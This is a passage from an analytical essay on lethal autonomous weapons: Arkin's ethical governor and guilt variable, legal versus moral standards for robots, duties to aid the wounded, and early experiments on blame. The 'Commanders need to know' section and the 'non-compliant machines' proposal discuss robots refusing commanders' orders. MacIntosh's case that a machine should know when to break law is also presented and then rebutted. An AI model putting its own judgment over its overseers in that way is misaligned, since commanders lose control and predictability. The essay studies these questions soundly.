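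In one test, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The software found a place to drop a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. A careful officer could have made the same choice. But the software's choice depends on the grade given to the target, and whoever marks it as a 5 has already made most of the proportionality judgment. The law forbids "excessive" harm without giving a number, so a person has to supply one before the mission. The prototype used hypothetical values.

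### The funeral

In another test, a simulated drone flies a fixed route and is authorized to attack gatherings of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside marked kill zones. It finds enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery inside one of the zones. The control program, which in these tests always proposes attacking an identified enemy, issues a command to fire.

The governor turns the sensor data into logical statements that the target is identified, is in the kill zone, is a gathering of soldiers, and is near a cultural landmark. One rule prohibits attacking an identified target near a cultural landmark, and the cemetery counts as a landmark under the rules. The governor therefore blocks the attack without checking the obligations, and the commander learns why. Arkin loosely based the case on a real event.

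The robot does the decent thing by holding its fire, but it does so because the mourners are in a cemetery, not because they are burying the dead. If they left and stopped further down the road, still inside the kill zone, the prohibition would no longer apply. The robot would still have the authority to attack gatherings, so it would start looking for a proportionate way to bomb them. A soldier who held her fire out of respect for a funeral would probably hold it on the road as well.

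### The helicopter and the wounded man

Arkin's 2007 report also examines a real engagement in Iraq, filmed at night from an American Apache helicopter. The crew had fired on several men they took for insurgents, and one of them was still moving. The crew recognised that he was wounded, then fired at him again on instruction.

With the governor in place, the robot could fire the first shots if its orders required an attack on such men. Once the man was down, the prohibition on attacking people who are *hors de combat* would block the second burst, regardless of what the person on the radio wanted. When a target has surrendered or is wounded, the published algorithm changes his status to non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner.

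This is a clear improvement on what the crew did, provided the robot can tell that the man is wounded. Arkin's *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* lists recognising people who are *hors de combat* among the profound technical problems still to solve. A man moving on the ground may be crawling for cover or reaching for a rifle.

The governor does little for the man after that. Its message may save him, since the soldiers who capture him must care for him. But no rule requires the robot to call a medic, stay with him or check that anybody comes. In this software, every "obligation" is an obligation to fire. If no friendly troops are nearby, the man can bleed to death without the robot breaking any of its rules.

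An engineer could easily change the message to go to a medic as well. Making the governor respond to casualties in general would be harder, because it runs only when the control program proposes a lethal action. When a robot passes the Marine with the broken femur, the program proposes no attack, so the governor doesn't run. Some other component would have to detect him and propose helping.

Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that their robot has no model of compassion and that some people may consider this a serious deficit. They reply that a robot that strictly obeys the law and its rules of engagement does show compassion for civilians and the wounded, because the law already contains a good deal of it. They are right about the law, but its clearest examples of compassion are the duties to search for and care for the wounded, which fall to the rest of the army rather than to the governor.

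### A variable called guilt

The governor works before a shot. Afterwards, a second component, the *ethical adaptor*, keeps a number that Arkin's team calls guilt. They say that the robot feels nothing and that the number only changes what the robot does next.

After each attack, the robot estimates the damage from its own sensors and from reports by people on the ground. Guilt rises if the actual damage of some type exceeds the earlier estimate by more than a set margin, or if a human criticises the robot. The amount added is

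$$\text{Guilt} = a(\beta - \theta)$$

where $\beta$ measures how bad the result was, $\theta$ is a threshold set for the robot before the mission, and $a$ is a scaling factor between 0 and 1, which is lower for more important missions. The total never falls during a mission unless an operator overrides it. As it rises, the robot loses its weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum, it loses all of them until its commanders have reviewed what happened, though it can still scout.

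In one simulation, a robot helicopter bombs an enemy unit after calculating that no civilians will be harmed. Ground troops then report two dead non-combatants, and the robot's sensors show a badly damaged building. The two deaths add 2 points to $\beta$, exceeding the permitted level adds 50, and the excess damage to the building adds 25. With $a$ at 0.75, the robot's guilt value rises by 0.75 × 77 = 57.75, before any deduction for the threshold. A value of 100 disables every weapon. Arkin and colleagues chose these weights arbitrarily, to show that the mechanism works.

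The mechanism makes sense as a response to faulty estimates, since it is prudent to take away a robot's bombs when it has just badly misjudged the effects of one. It is less convincing as a model of guilt. If the robot predicts that two civilians will die and two do, the self-assessment adds no guilt, whereas a decent soldier might be haunted by deaths she had foreseen and the law allowed. The scaling factor also makes the same mistake count for less on an important mission, when commanders may be least willing to lose a weapon.

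### Accepting responsibility

Sparrow has objected that if an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime, there may be nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible. Arkin's answer is the *responsibility advisor*, which operators use before the mission. Under the design that Arkin and colleagues describe, the operator must:

- confirm that she has had training and knows of any later changes to the prohibitions
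- read every obligation that could make the robot fire, with its justification, and accept each one by ticking a box
- consider similar past missions and what expert ethicists thought of them
- give final authorisation.

Responsibility also falls on the people who write the rules of engagement and on those who translate them into code. Assigning responsibility this way makes it much harder for anyone to claim later that they did not know what the robot would do, but it works less well for accidents. An operator who ticked a box next to "engage enemy convoys" did not agree to an attack on a school bus that the sensors misread, and people who tick many boxes before every mission tend to stop reading them. Arkin's team say it would be naive to claim the advisor solves every problem of responsibility.

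Arkin's team thinks a robot should refuse an unlawful order, but they would let a human overrule it. Walzer argued that a leader facing imminent catastrophe might have to override the laws of war and bear the guilt for it. Arkin's team would never let the robot make that decision, but a human could make it after being warned and explicitly accepting responsibility. Permanent changes to the stored legal rules require special two-key permission.

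In the helicopter case, anyone who wanted to kill the wounded man would have had to override a prohibition the machine had just displayed. The man might still have died, but nobody could have blamed confusion. An override meant for catastrophes would need strict limits, though, or commanders might use it for convenience.

### Better than the soldiers

Arkin expects robots to obey the law of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. He points out that they lack fear and anger, and need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the human tendency under stress to fit new information to existing beliefs. As an example, he cites the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

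His main evidence about soldiers is the Surgeon General's 2006 survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq, which Wood also cites. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and 17 per cent of each group would have treated all non-combatants as insurgents. More than a third of each group accepted torture if it would save a comrade's life. Only 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of marines said they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent non-combatant.

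These answers are disturbing, but they don't measure how often soldiers kill unlawfully. Most of them concern attitudes. The few soldiers who admitted to harming non-combatants unnecessarily said they had hit or kicked them, and the governor has no rules about such acts. The true figures may be higher, since people under-report their own misconduct. The survey also covers only one army's troops in one counterinsurgency, and Arkin (2015) would keep these robots out of counterinsurgencies because they would meet too many civilians.

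The comparison also needs evidence about robots, which so far comes only from simulation. Arkin's team ran the governor and the adaptor in MissionLab, their laboratory's software for planning and simulating robot missions. They assumed that a robot can identify targets accurately, which they say existing technology could not do in most situations. The tests therefore show that the logic blocks an attack when given the right facts and rules, but not how often a robot in a real war would have either.

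Arkin called his first steps "very preliminary" in a passage that Schneier (2008) reproduced in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, and he later described the prototype as "baby-steps". The Army paid for the work with a three-year, $300,000 grant. According to Communications of the ACM, it was not clear when, if ever, the Defense Department meant to use the system, and there is no public record of any armed force fielding it.

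### Bounded morality

Arkin doesn't think a robot needs a human's full moral abilities to have a better record than a human. He relies on *bounded morality*, which he defines as keeping to moral standards within the situations a system was designed for, in this case specific battlefield missions. His examples are clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone, such as the one between North and South Korea. He would deploy the robots alongside soldiers, mainly in intense wars between states, with a human able to override them. He supports a moratorium on deployment until researchers know whether such machines would save civilians. He prefers this to a ban, which he thinks would end the research too early, but says he would not oppose a ban if the goal proved unreachable.

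Narrow missions make the design much more plausible. A robot guarding an empty strip of land needs few rules, and almost everyone it meets is not supposed to be there. But a North Korean soldier who runs south across the demilitarized zone may be attacking or defecting, and the robot has to tell which before he reaches the fence. Room clearing is a strange choice for the list, because families may be inside, and soldiers who surrender indoors do so at close range with only a second or two to make it clear. Sparrow expected surrender to be hardest to recognize in this kind of fighting.

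Even a robot with a narrow mission may encounter casualties. The sniper's latest victim may be lying wounded in the street when the robot arrives, and a robot with rules only about snipers will not help him.

### Does following the law take more than following rules?

In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2022) accepts for the sake of argument that obeying the law of war is the right test for lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). But Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy, argues that the test is far harder than it looks.

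One difficulty is that some laws are much more specific than others. Some specify an exact act in an exact situation, as a line of computer code does, while others are almost as general as "treat people with respect". Another is vague language. Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air, but what this requires depends largely on the meaning of "reasonable", which varies between communities. The third is that nobody can apply each rule in isolation. The Hague Regulations forbid killing enemies "treacherously", and lawyers generally read this as a ban on assassination, which a machine could not work out from the sentence alone.

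His best example involves medical vehicles. The First Geneva Convention protects vehicles marked with a red cross. In counterinsurgencies, however, rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire on unmarked civilian vehicles, even ones that appeared to be giving medical care, because insurgents used such vehicles to recover weapons. Suppose Arkin's robot detects men lifting a casualty into an unmarked pickup truck, and its orders require it to attack vehicles that come to collect weapons. If the software has no rule for unmarked ambulances and the sensors classify the truck as a collection vehicle, the governor will permit the shot. A soldier might notice the men's stretcher and consider the purpose of the red cross rule.

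Schieman considers the reply that a commander needs only a machine whose behaviour complies with the law, whether or not it follows rules in any deeper sense. He has some sympathy with this, but points out that a network trained on examples of lawful attacks might learn something that only resembles the ban on targeting civilians, and that nobody could look inside the network to check. He also doubts that such networks could cope with situations unlike their training data. He wrote this when ChatGPT was new, and that doubt has held up less well than his point about checking.

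Arkin's design largely avoids the problem of checking, because people can read its rules. But explicit rules bring back the difficulty of interpretation. The governor never decides what "excessive" means, because somebody has already filled in the table of necessity grades. This can work if the mission is narrow enough for people to foresee what will happen. In a less predictable mission, the robot will have only its rules to apply to cases that the people who wrote them never considered.

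### A case that no program can decide

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) look for a limit that better engineering could not remove. They construct a case in which no program can always find the right choice, even though one choice is clearly right, all the information is available and nothing happens by chance.

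In the military version, cars drive themselves in linked convoys, and terrorists have been tampering with the control software to cause mass crashes. The army sends drones to land on suspicious vehicles and read the autopilot's code. A drone must use lethal force to stop the convoy if the code is malicious, and must not use it if the code is harmless.

The obstacle is the *halting problem*, which Alan Turing studied in the 1930s. No program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. The proof is short:

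1. Suppose there were a checker that always gave the right answer.
2. Use it to build a new program. Given the code of any program, the new one has the checker predict whether that program stops when it receives its own code as input. If the prediction is "stops", the new program runs forever. If the prediction is "runs forever", it stops.
3. Give the new program its own code. If the checker predicts that it stops, it runs forever, and if the checker predicts that it runs forever, it stops.
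4. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

Englert and colleagues extend this result to whether a program will ever execute a particular instruction, such as one that crashes the convoy. The question remains undecidable even for programs that always finish quickly on any input, because there are infinitely many inputs. A drone that tries to evaluate every possible autopilot will therefore accept some malicious code, reject some harmless code, or never reach an answer.

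The mathematics is sound, but it tells us only a limited amount about war. Englert and colleagues call their situation artificial and do not say how often such cases would arise in practice. They also make no claim about what a human could do, so the theorem does not show that a person would judge the code better.

The argument also does little damage to Arkin's design, because the robot doesn't fire by default. A drone that can't reach an answer holds its fire, so an undecidable question never leads it to kill innocent passengers. It may let a malicious convoy crash, which is terrible, but that is a failure to protect people, not an unlawful attack. Duties to rescue have no such safe default, so this kind of argument would be a bigger problem for a robot that had them.

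Englert and colleagues suggest that makers of intelligent machines should supply a computer-checkable proof that their software meets its specification. This could work for the governor, whose logic is fairly simple. An engineer might prove that no lethal command gets through while a prohibition applies, but the proof would not cover a camera that mistakes a stretcher for a rocket launcher. Englert and colleagues also worry that a government might misuse their theorem to excuse a massacre as a "provably" unavoidable malfunction. That would be a bad excuse, since the government chose to send the machine.

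### Is the design ethical enough?

The philosopher Ryan Tonkens thinks Arkin sets too low a standard. In *Should Autonomous Robots Be Pacifists?* (2013), he argues that people who choose a robot's values should give it the values that people ought to have. He believes people ought to be pacifists, and concludes that they should not program robots to kill. Even if robots obeyed the law and made war somewhat less inhumane, he thinks those gains would not make up for the harm that modern war does.

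Arkin has a reply to this kind of objection, though he does not address it to Tonkens. He says he opposes all killing and hopes nobody ever needs these weapons. His argument applies only once people have gone to war, when civilians will die and technology might reduce the number. This is a good answer for most people, since most are not pacifists.

But someone who rejects pacifism can still accept part of Tonkens's argument. It is reasonable to judge a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier against other frightened nineteen-year-olds. The engineers who write a robot's rules work in safety and can take years over them, so the record of soldiers in Iraq is a poor measure of what they owe the people their robot will encounter. If they could make the robot circle above the wounded man until someone reached him, using only a little fuel, the fact that a helicopter crew once did worse would not be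 a good enough reason to leave that out.

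## Why do some argue that robots should be held to law and not to morality?

Engineers could build a robot that did more for a wounded man than Arkin's design does, but some writers on military robots would advise against it. George Lucas, a philosopher who has taught at the US Naval Academy, writes in *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies* (2013) that "we neither want nor need our unmanned systems to be ethical". He wants safe, reliable machines programmed to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. He thinks moral deliberation will remain a human activity for the foreseeable future.

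Lucas objects partly to the word "ethics". Some people use it for their own sense of right and wrong, some for good outcomes and some for obeying the law, so they often argue without realizing they mean different things. Many engineers take talk of ethics as an attempt to stop their work. Lucas would rather give them a specification and tell them to stop only if they can't meet it.

### States have agreed on the law

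Every state has joined the Geneva Conventions, but states have no comparable agreement on how kind soldiers should be to one another in battle. A government that gave its robots a moral code would be choosing between rival codes for everyone the robots met. Lin and colleagues therefore recommended the law of war and the rules of engagement as "a proxy for a full-fledged morality". An engineer who uses this proxy doesn't have to decide whether any moral principle holds in every case, or how morality relates to law.

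However, Lin and colleagues meant the proxy as a stopgap, because they thought the software of 2008 could not handle any of the main ethical theories. In the long run, they preferred a robot that combined fixed rules with learning and had part of a good soldier's character. They also thought a machine with limited moral abilities was better than an "ethically blind" one. Software has improved much since then, so their report only weakly supports a permanent legal standard.

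States have also agreed on less than it seems. The law sets no figure for "excessive" civilian harm, so Lin and colleagues ask whether a robot may kill one high-ranking enemy if five civilians will die. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that legal concepts that depend on context have proved difficult to translate into code, even for simple rules. In *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012), the law professors Anderson and Waxman want to regulate autonomous weapons through the existing rules of distinction and proportionality, but they acknowledge that choosing the weights for a proportionality judgment is partly an ethical problem. Someone must therefore make a moral judgment to set those weights, even for a robot that follows only the law.

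Agreeing on a rule also doesn't make it right. Anderson and Waxman recall that a church council banned the crossbow in 1139 but still let Christians use it against non-Christians. A machine could have followed this rule perfectly and still shot non-Christians.

On duties of aid, the argument from agreement supports those who want robots to meet moral obligations as well as legal ones. States agreed in 1949 that armies must search for the wounded and care for them, so an army that programs its robots to report casualties isn't imposing a private morality on anyone. People disagree mainly about priorities, such as whether a robot should help a Marine when twelve patients are waiting for the medicine it is carrying.

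### Lawyers can review a weapon before anyone uses it

Armies already have a procedure for checking whether a weapon is legal. When a state party to Additional Protocol I studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, Article 36 requires it to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state's lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at military targets. Because an autonomous weapon directs itself, they also need evidence of how well it distinguishes soldiers from civilians.

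The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews its weapons anyway. Anderson and Waxman report that US military lawyers have rejected some proposed weapons, including blinding lasers. Anderson and Waxman want legal review of autonomous weapons to begin during research, because government lawyers will be under pressure to justify a weapon once the money has been spent and the design is settled.

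Lucas adds a standard for the testing, which he calls the modified "Arkin test". A robot passes if it follows the law at least as reliably as people doing the same job in similar conditions, and testers must measure the human record first. Suppose soldiers wrongly fire on a surrendering enemy in 1 per cent of cases. Since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$, a robot would need to complete about 300 independent trials without an error before testers could be 95 per cent confident that its error rate was lower. If soldiers made this mistake once in a thousand cases, the robot would need about 3,000 error-free trials.

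Such numbers are only as reliable as the trials that produce them. Lin and colleagues warn that testing will not find every fault, because test sites differ from battlefields and a robot's program may run to millions of lines. They cite a South African robotic cannon that malfunctioned in 2007, killing nine soldiers on its own side and wounding 14.

Precise rules are easier to test, and a moral rule can be more precise than a legal one. Proportionality is a legal rule, but Anderson and Waxman say that no accepted formula settles specific cases, so testers would have no agreed answers to check the robot's decisions against, except in flagrant cases. A moral rule that the robot must report anyone lying still beside the road is easy to test, because an army could lay 300 dummies along a route and count how many the robot missed.

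Article 36 also does little to ensure that robots help anyone. It covers weapons and ways of fighting, so a state may never submit an unarmed supply vehicle for legal review. Even if it did, the reviewers would check whether international law prohibits the vehicle's use, and a robot that drove past every casualty might well pass. An army that wanted its robots to help the wounded would need a separate test, perhaps run by its medical service.

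### Commanders need to know what a robot will do

Lin and colleagues describe a commander who orders a robot to attack a house where insurgents are hiding. The robot's sensors see through the walls and detect many children inside. Its rules of engagement require it to minimise civilian casualties, so it refuses. The robot may have better information than the officer, but an army depends on people following legitimate orders. Lin and colleagues also worry that if robots may refuse orders, soldiers will claim a wider right to refuse them.

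The robot in this example refuses because of its rules of engagement, not any further morality. A commander who wanted a machine that never refused an order would therefore have to reject legal constraints as well as moral ones. Lin and colleagues elsewhere count such refusals as an advantage, since a robot bound by the law of war will not obey an order to break it.

A robot that abandons its mission to help someone may also leave other people without a delivery they are relying on. Lucas holds that people owe their own troops every possible reduction of risk. Both a platoon that is running out of ammunition and the Marine with the broken leg could reasonably invoke this principle.

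Lucas's own solution is for the robot to ask a human for instructions. In a 2013 talk, which Green summarises in *Robot Morality*, Lucas imagined a robotic submarine on a surveillance mission that meets warships which might attack it. Human commanders often have to contact their superiors before they use force in such situations, and Lucas thought it very unlikely that anyone would give a robot more authority than a human commander has. Similarly, a supply robot that found a casualty could ask an officer whether to stop.

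*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) proposes conditions for machines that refuse commands. The machine must be able to give its reasons, and its operators should sometimes reject them, because the machine may be wrong. It must also be able to identify which commands to consider refusing, since examining every one would slow it down. The robot that found the Marine could report what it had seen and how long it expected to stay, and an officer who knew about an ambulance nearby could order the robot to move on.

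This doesn't help when the radio is dead, but an officer can set a limit in advance. Suppose the robot normally takes an hour to reach the hospital and may spend at most 15 minutes helping casualties along the way. If nothing else goes wrong, the medicine will arrive between 60 and 75 minutes after it sets out, and the surgeons can plan for that. The officer can set the limit at zero when the cargo is urgent. A robot that decided case by case how long to stop might save more people, but its arrival would be harder to predict.

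### An enemy could exploit compassion

Anderson and Waxman observe that irregular forces can usually invent new ways of violating the law of war faster than the United States can invent technology to counter them. Fighters could stop a robot medic by feigning wounds, which requires no technology. Lin and colleagues have a related reason for not making a military robot altruistic toward everyone. They want it to be fierce toward its enemies and helpful to its allies. That may describe a warrior well, but a robot medic that helped only its allies would violate the First Geneva Convention.

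Lin and colleagues mention in a footnote that sea vessels had a long-standing moral obligation to rescue survivors of sunken ships. In 1942, an American bomber attacked a U-boat that was helping survivors of the liner *Laconia* and displaying a red cross flag. Shortly afterward, the German navy released its submarines from the obligation in the Laconia Order, because submarines had little room for survivors and were exposed to attack on the surface. Other navies soon did the same.

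The duty to protect ships' crews was partly a legal one, so its failure in war does little to show that armies should keep to law because moral duties fail in combat. Anderson and Waxman describe how the London Naval Treaty of 1930 required submarines to move a crew to a place of safety before sinking the ship, and how this proved impracticable in the Second World War. After the war, states still wrote a duty to search for the shipwrecked into the Second Geneva Convention, although only as far as was possible.

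An enemy can exploit legal restraint just as it can exploit compassion. Insurgents hide among civilians because they expect the other side to hold its fire, and they could put weapons in an ambulance for the same reason. The usual response is to punish the abuse and reduce what the enemy gains from it, not to conclude that armies should stop sparing civilians and ambulances.

It may be harder to punish people for tricking robots than for tricking soldiers. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by pretending to be wounded, but a robot is probably not an "adversary" under this rule, so someone who faked a broken leg to steal a robot's cargo might not have broken it. This is a good reason to limit what can be lost when a robot stops, but not to make it ignore everyone on the road.

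### Blame must stay with people

Lucas argues that machines cannot commit war crimes because they have no beliefs, intentions or desires, and that nobody could hold one accountable. *Warfare* (2026) makes a similar argument from criminal law. A machine has no *mens rea*, or guilty mind, so the threat of punishment can't make it more careful, and the person who decided to use it may be a better candidate for blame. Lundgren and Wood draw a comparison with how courts distinguish adults of normal capacity from children and people who are temporarily insane. Calling a robot "moral" is dangerous because an officer might blame the robot for her own decision.

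Lucas distinguishes honest mistakes from reckless ones. If a robot fails even though its makers took due care, he would treat the failure as product liability, so that victims or their families receive compensation. If people ignored safety rules or falsified test results, he would have courts prosecute them, in some cases for war crimes. He would also require everyone who works on such systems to attend at least eight hours of training and sign a copy of his precepts.

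Some deaths caused by military robots leave nobody guilty. Lin and colleagues point out that civil courts can divide responsibility, assigning 10 per cent to one party and 90 per cent to another, but this works better for compensation than for guilt. The British Ministry of Defence held in 2011 that legal responsibility lies with the last person to authorise a specific activity. Anderson and Waxman doubt that this rule will work as intended. They expect that the officer will either escape blame by relying on an approved design or be responsible without being at fault. In the second case, they question whether anyone will enforce the rule.

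Some argue that trials are only one way of enforcing the law of war, and that insisting on them could block machines that would save civilians. This argument is reasonable for armed forces with good internal discipline, but less persuasive for those that have never punished anyone.

Anderson and Waxman also point out that robots might make some decisions easier to challenge. Courts have almost never convicted a commander for an honest misjudgment of proportionality, partly because commanders make that judgment in their heads. If a machine estimated the likely harm, lawyers could demand its code and find out how its makers chose the numbers.

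The same is true of duties of aid. If a medical officer approves a 15-minute limit and a patient dies because of the delay, a court can ask her why she chose that figure. If a robot makes its own trade-offs, somebody approved the robot but not the particular trade-off that killed the patient. The objection about blame is therefore much stronger against open-ended moral reasoning than against a fixed duty.

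The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues instead that a useful military robot should be able to interpret and respond to human blame. Arkin's "guilt" variable already does this in a simple way by rising when a person criticises the robot. Such a response might prevent the next mistake, but a bereaved family would still have no one to hold to account.

### How much morality the legal view keeps

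Lucas says that discussions of ethics are largely irrelevant to today's unmanned systems, but his precepts use moral terms. They apply to missions that are "legally permissible and morally justifiable", and they make it "morally required" to use a robot if it both reduces the danger to one's own people and follows the law better than they do. In the talk that Green summarises, Lucas said that machines definitely could not have a conscience, but that engineers could "maybe" design them to comply with the laws of war "and the demands of morality". So Lucas doesn't reject moral standards. He wants people to do the moral thinking and machines to behave accordingly, which would allow a duty of aid if people decided that robots should have one.

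The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, is even more enthusiastic about machines that apply the law. He argues that the rule of law is meant to govern everyone by impartial principles, but people are biased, tired and weak-willed. A programmer can work without the pressure of battle while colleagues check for mistakes. MacIntosh imagines a government that wants to help one side in a civil war but fears that its allies will take revenge for old religious conflicts. Instead of arming these allies, the government could send autonomous weapons that it has programmed itself, which might spare lives and break the cycle of revenge.

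MacIntosh concludes that a machine could not fully understand law without morality, though part of his reasoning sounds like an argument for holding robots to law alone. He describes a "rote" conception of law, in which officials apply clear rules literally, and a "deliberation" conception, in which law is a continuing argument about what the rules mean and where they apply. He thinks machines could do a good deal even under the second conception, because several interpretations of a case are often defensible. A program could choose one at random, search past judgments for support, and produce a verdict a lawyer would find plausible.

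But on either conception, he says, understanding law includes knowing that one should sometimes break it. One cannot always learn when from other laws, so a machine that obeyed blindly would not fully understand law. To take full part in the legal system, it would also need to be able to reason morally.

Giving a military robot permission to break the law would be dangerous, even if it did so only out of mercy. Suppose a supply robot carrying a dying soldier displays a red cross to which it isn't entitled. The enemy might let it through, and the soldier might live. But an enemy who discovered the trick would have less reason to spare the next real ambulance, and the robot wouldn't see the later patients it had put at risk.

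MacIntosh describes how people divide moral work. Legislators make laws, judges interpret them and police officers make arrests, and nobody expects one person to be good at all of these jobs. He argues that a robot likewise needs only enough morality for its role. A robot medic could know how to recognise a casualty and when to call for help, while an officer made any decisions about breaking the law. This suggests that the force as a whole could have the moral judgment MacIntosh thinks law requires without every robot needing it.

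### A robot that "won't really care"

A more basic objection is that a machine cannot meet any moral duty, however simple. Noel Sharkey raised this kind of objection when he told Tucker that a robot "won't really care." In his view, a robot lacks moral agency, so if it stops for the Marine, it is only carrying out a designer's idea of what is right.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, develop this kind of objection in more detail. Purves and Jenkins later rejected Sparrow's argument that autonomous weapons deny their targets respect, but here they and Strawser offer two objections to the weapons themselves. The first is that nobody can write moral judgment down as a complete set of rules, so a machine that runs on rules can't reproduce it. A machine that learned from examples might seem to avoid this problem. Their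 second objection applies even if a machine always makes the choice that a good person would make:

1. When someone makes a decision as serious as killing, it matters morally that she acts for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states, such as beliefs and desires, or an awareness that certain facts count in favour of the action.
3. A machine has neither.
4. So a machine that kills the right person still doesn't kill for the right reasons, and this counts against using it.

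Purves and colleagues support the first premise with the example of a racist who joins the army because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity. His country happens to be fighting a just war against them, and he follows every rule. Most people would still think there was something wrong with sending him if another soldier was available. An autonomous weapon has no motives, good or bad, so they also compare it to a soldier who feels nothing about the people he kills.

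The racist soldier is a less helpful comparison because one reason not to send him is that he might commit a massacre as soon as he thought he could get away with it. Readers are meant to assume that he never will, but that fear is hard to put aside. The soldier without feelings is a better comparison, and many people would be less sure that sending him was wrong, particularly if he made fewer mistakes than anyone else.

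The argument is weaker still when the task is rescue. Suppose a medic treats the wounded only because she wants a medal. Her motives aren't admirable, but no commander would keep her from a bleeding man for that reason, and the man would not want him to. Unlike bandaging a leg, killing needs a justification, so it is easier to see why the killer's reasons might matter. Purves and colleagues hope their objections do not also apply to unarmed autonomous machines, but they admit that this may be unavoidable.

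MacIntosh discusses nursing the dying as a possible exception. He thinks that doing it properly requires loving compassion, so a machine that did only the physical work would be second best, though acceptable if there were too few nurses. He also notes that a lack of feeling can sometimes be an advantage. A wounded soldier may also want someone to hold his hand, but he needs a tourniquet more urgently.

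### Whose duty is it?

People who want robots to help the wounded can accept nearly everything Sharkey says about machines. If a robot carries out its designer's idea of ethics, the designer and the commander who sends it are the ones who meet or neglect a duty. The Geneva Conventions already place the duty to care for the wounded on the parties to the conflict. Similarly, the people who install a defibrillator in a railway station care about the patient, or at least act as if they do, and nobody objects that the device itself doesn't care when it detects whether his heart needs a shock.

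This reply works best when the designers have foreseen the situation. Compassion also helps people notice things that no one told them to look for. A human medic who cares about her patients might realise that a quiet soldier is in more danger than a noisy one, or go back because something about him worried her. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, call it plausible that robots will lack capacities such as empathy that are essential to human moral decisions. If so, a robot may overlook people its designers would have wanted it to help.

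MacIntosh suggests that, as a substitute for feeling, a machine could be less likely to adopt a goal the more that goal would interfere with other people's goals. Engineers could perhaps build this without knowing how to make a machine suffer. But as he describes it, the substitute only stops a robot from getting in people's way, so a robot could satisfy it by driving carefully around the Marine. To help him, the robot would also need some tendency to adopt his goals, such as staying alive.

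MacIntosh still holds that a fully moral and legal agent must care. He would release an autonomous device to choose its own behaviour only if it could do the right things for the right reasons, at least in the situations it was likely to meet. This demanding condition applies to devices that choose for themselves. A robot that stops for 15 minutes because a medical officer told it to is not choosing in this sense, so the officer's reasons can take the place of its own.

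Lucas and Sharkey both start from the belief that a machine is not a moral agent, but they reach opposite policies because each adds a different premise. Lucas concludes that engineers should stop trying to make machines moral and instead make them lawful, because he assumes that lawful behaviour is enough as long as people remain accountable for it. Sharkey concludes that no one should leave the decision to kill to a machine, because he holds that this decision needs a moral agent and also doubts that autonomous weapons will be able to comply with the law.

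Anderson and Waxman say that one either accepts the principle behind the purely moral form of this objection or does not. They add that weapons will become autonomous gradually, so it will be difficult to say when a human has stopped deciding. This difficulty makes a ban harder to draft, but it doesn't show that the principle is wrong. People can know that it is wrong to leave a small child alone all day without knowing exactly what age makes it acceptable.

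In practice, Lucas is closer to Sharkey than their policies suggest. One of his precepts forbids delegating the decision to attack with lethal force solely to a machine without human oversight. He credits this principle to the philosopher Peter Asaro, who campaigns alongside Sharkey for a ban. Lucas and Sharkey disagree about how close the oversight must be, and about the treaty, which Lucas thinks states would ignore. Lucas also fears that a ban would hold back robots for disasters and humanitarian crises. Sharkey did not object to a system that schedules help for wounded soldiers, so he and Lucas may agree about the robot medic.

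### Which objections apply to a duty of aid?

Suppose an army buys two kinds of supply robot. One follows a rule approved by a medical officer. It reports anyone lying still beside the road, stops for up to 15 minutes unless its cargo is urgent, and leaves decisions about treatment to a medic on the radio. The other has a general instruction to do what is right and works out for itself what that means.

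An enemy who pretends to be hurt can delay either robot, and either may lose its cargo or reach its patients late. These objections count against any duty of aid, including the one in the Geneva Conventions. The law doesn't let an army respond by abandoning the wounded, so the army has to limit the risks that its robots take.

The objections about agreement, testing, predictability and blame apply mainly to the second kind, which might reach a conclusion that nobody had agreed to, tested or expected, and it would be hard to say who was to blame. For the first kind, states have already accepted a duty to look for the wounded, testers can count how many it misses, the hospital knows the longest delay, and the medical officer is responsible for the rule.

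Neither robot cares about the casualty. If meeting a moral duty requires caring, then neither robot can meet one. But the first robot still lets the people who sent it meet their own moral duties.

The first kind of robot does less well when a casualty doesn't fit its rule. The rule covers soldiers who are lying still, so the robot would drive past one who is sitting against a wall, bleeding slowly into his jacket, and the medical officer who approved the rule would never know he had been there. The second kind might work out that he needs help.

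## What have experiments found about people's and machines' judgments in such cases?

An army choosing between these two supply robots would want to know what people expect of a machine that finds a casualty, and whether the software makes good choices. Psychologists have studied these expectations since 2015, mostly by asking people about imaginary dilemmas. Most tests of software are newer, and their results depend heavily on what the testers count as a right answer.

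### The train in the mine

Malle and Scheutz, who worked together on the Navy-funded project, ran the 2015 study with three colleagues. In a later chapter on lethal dilemmas, Scheutz and Malle explain that they rewrote the trolley problem to compare directly how people see humans and robots when norms conflict. In their version, a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes. Some participants read about a repairman who can let it crash or switch it to a side track, where it will kill one miner. Others read the same story about a repair robot.

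The team ran two online experiments with 316 participants in total. Participants more strongly expected the robot than the repairman to sacrifice one miner to save four, and they blamed the robot more than the repairman for doing nothing. They generally thought the repairman was allowed to switch the train, but they blamed him more for switching it than for leaving it alone.

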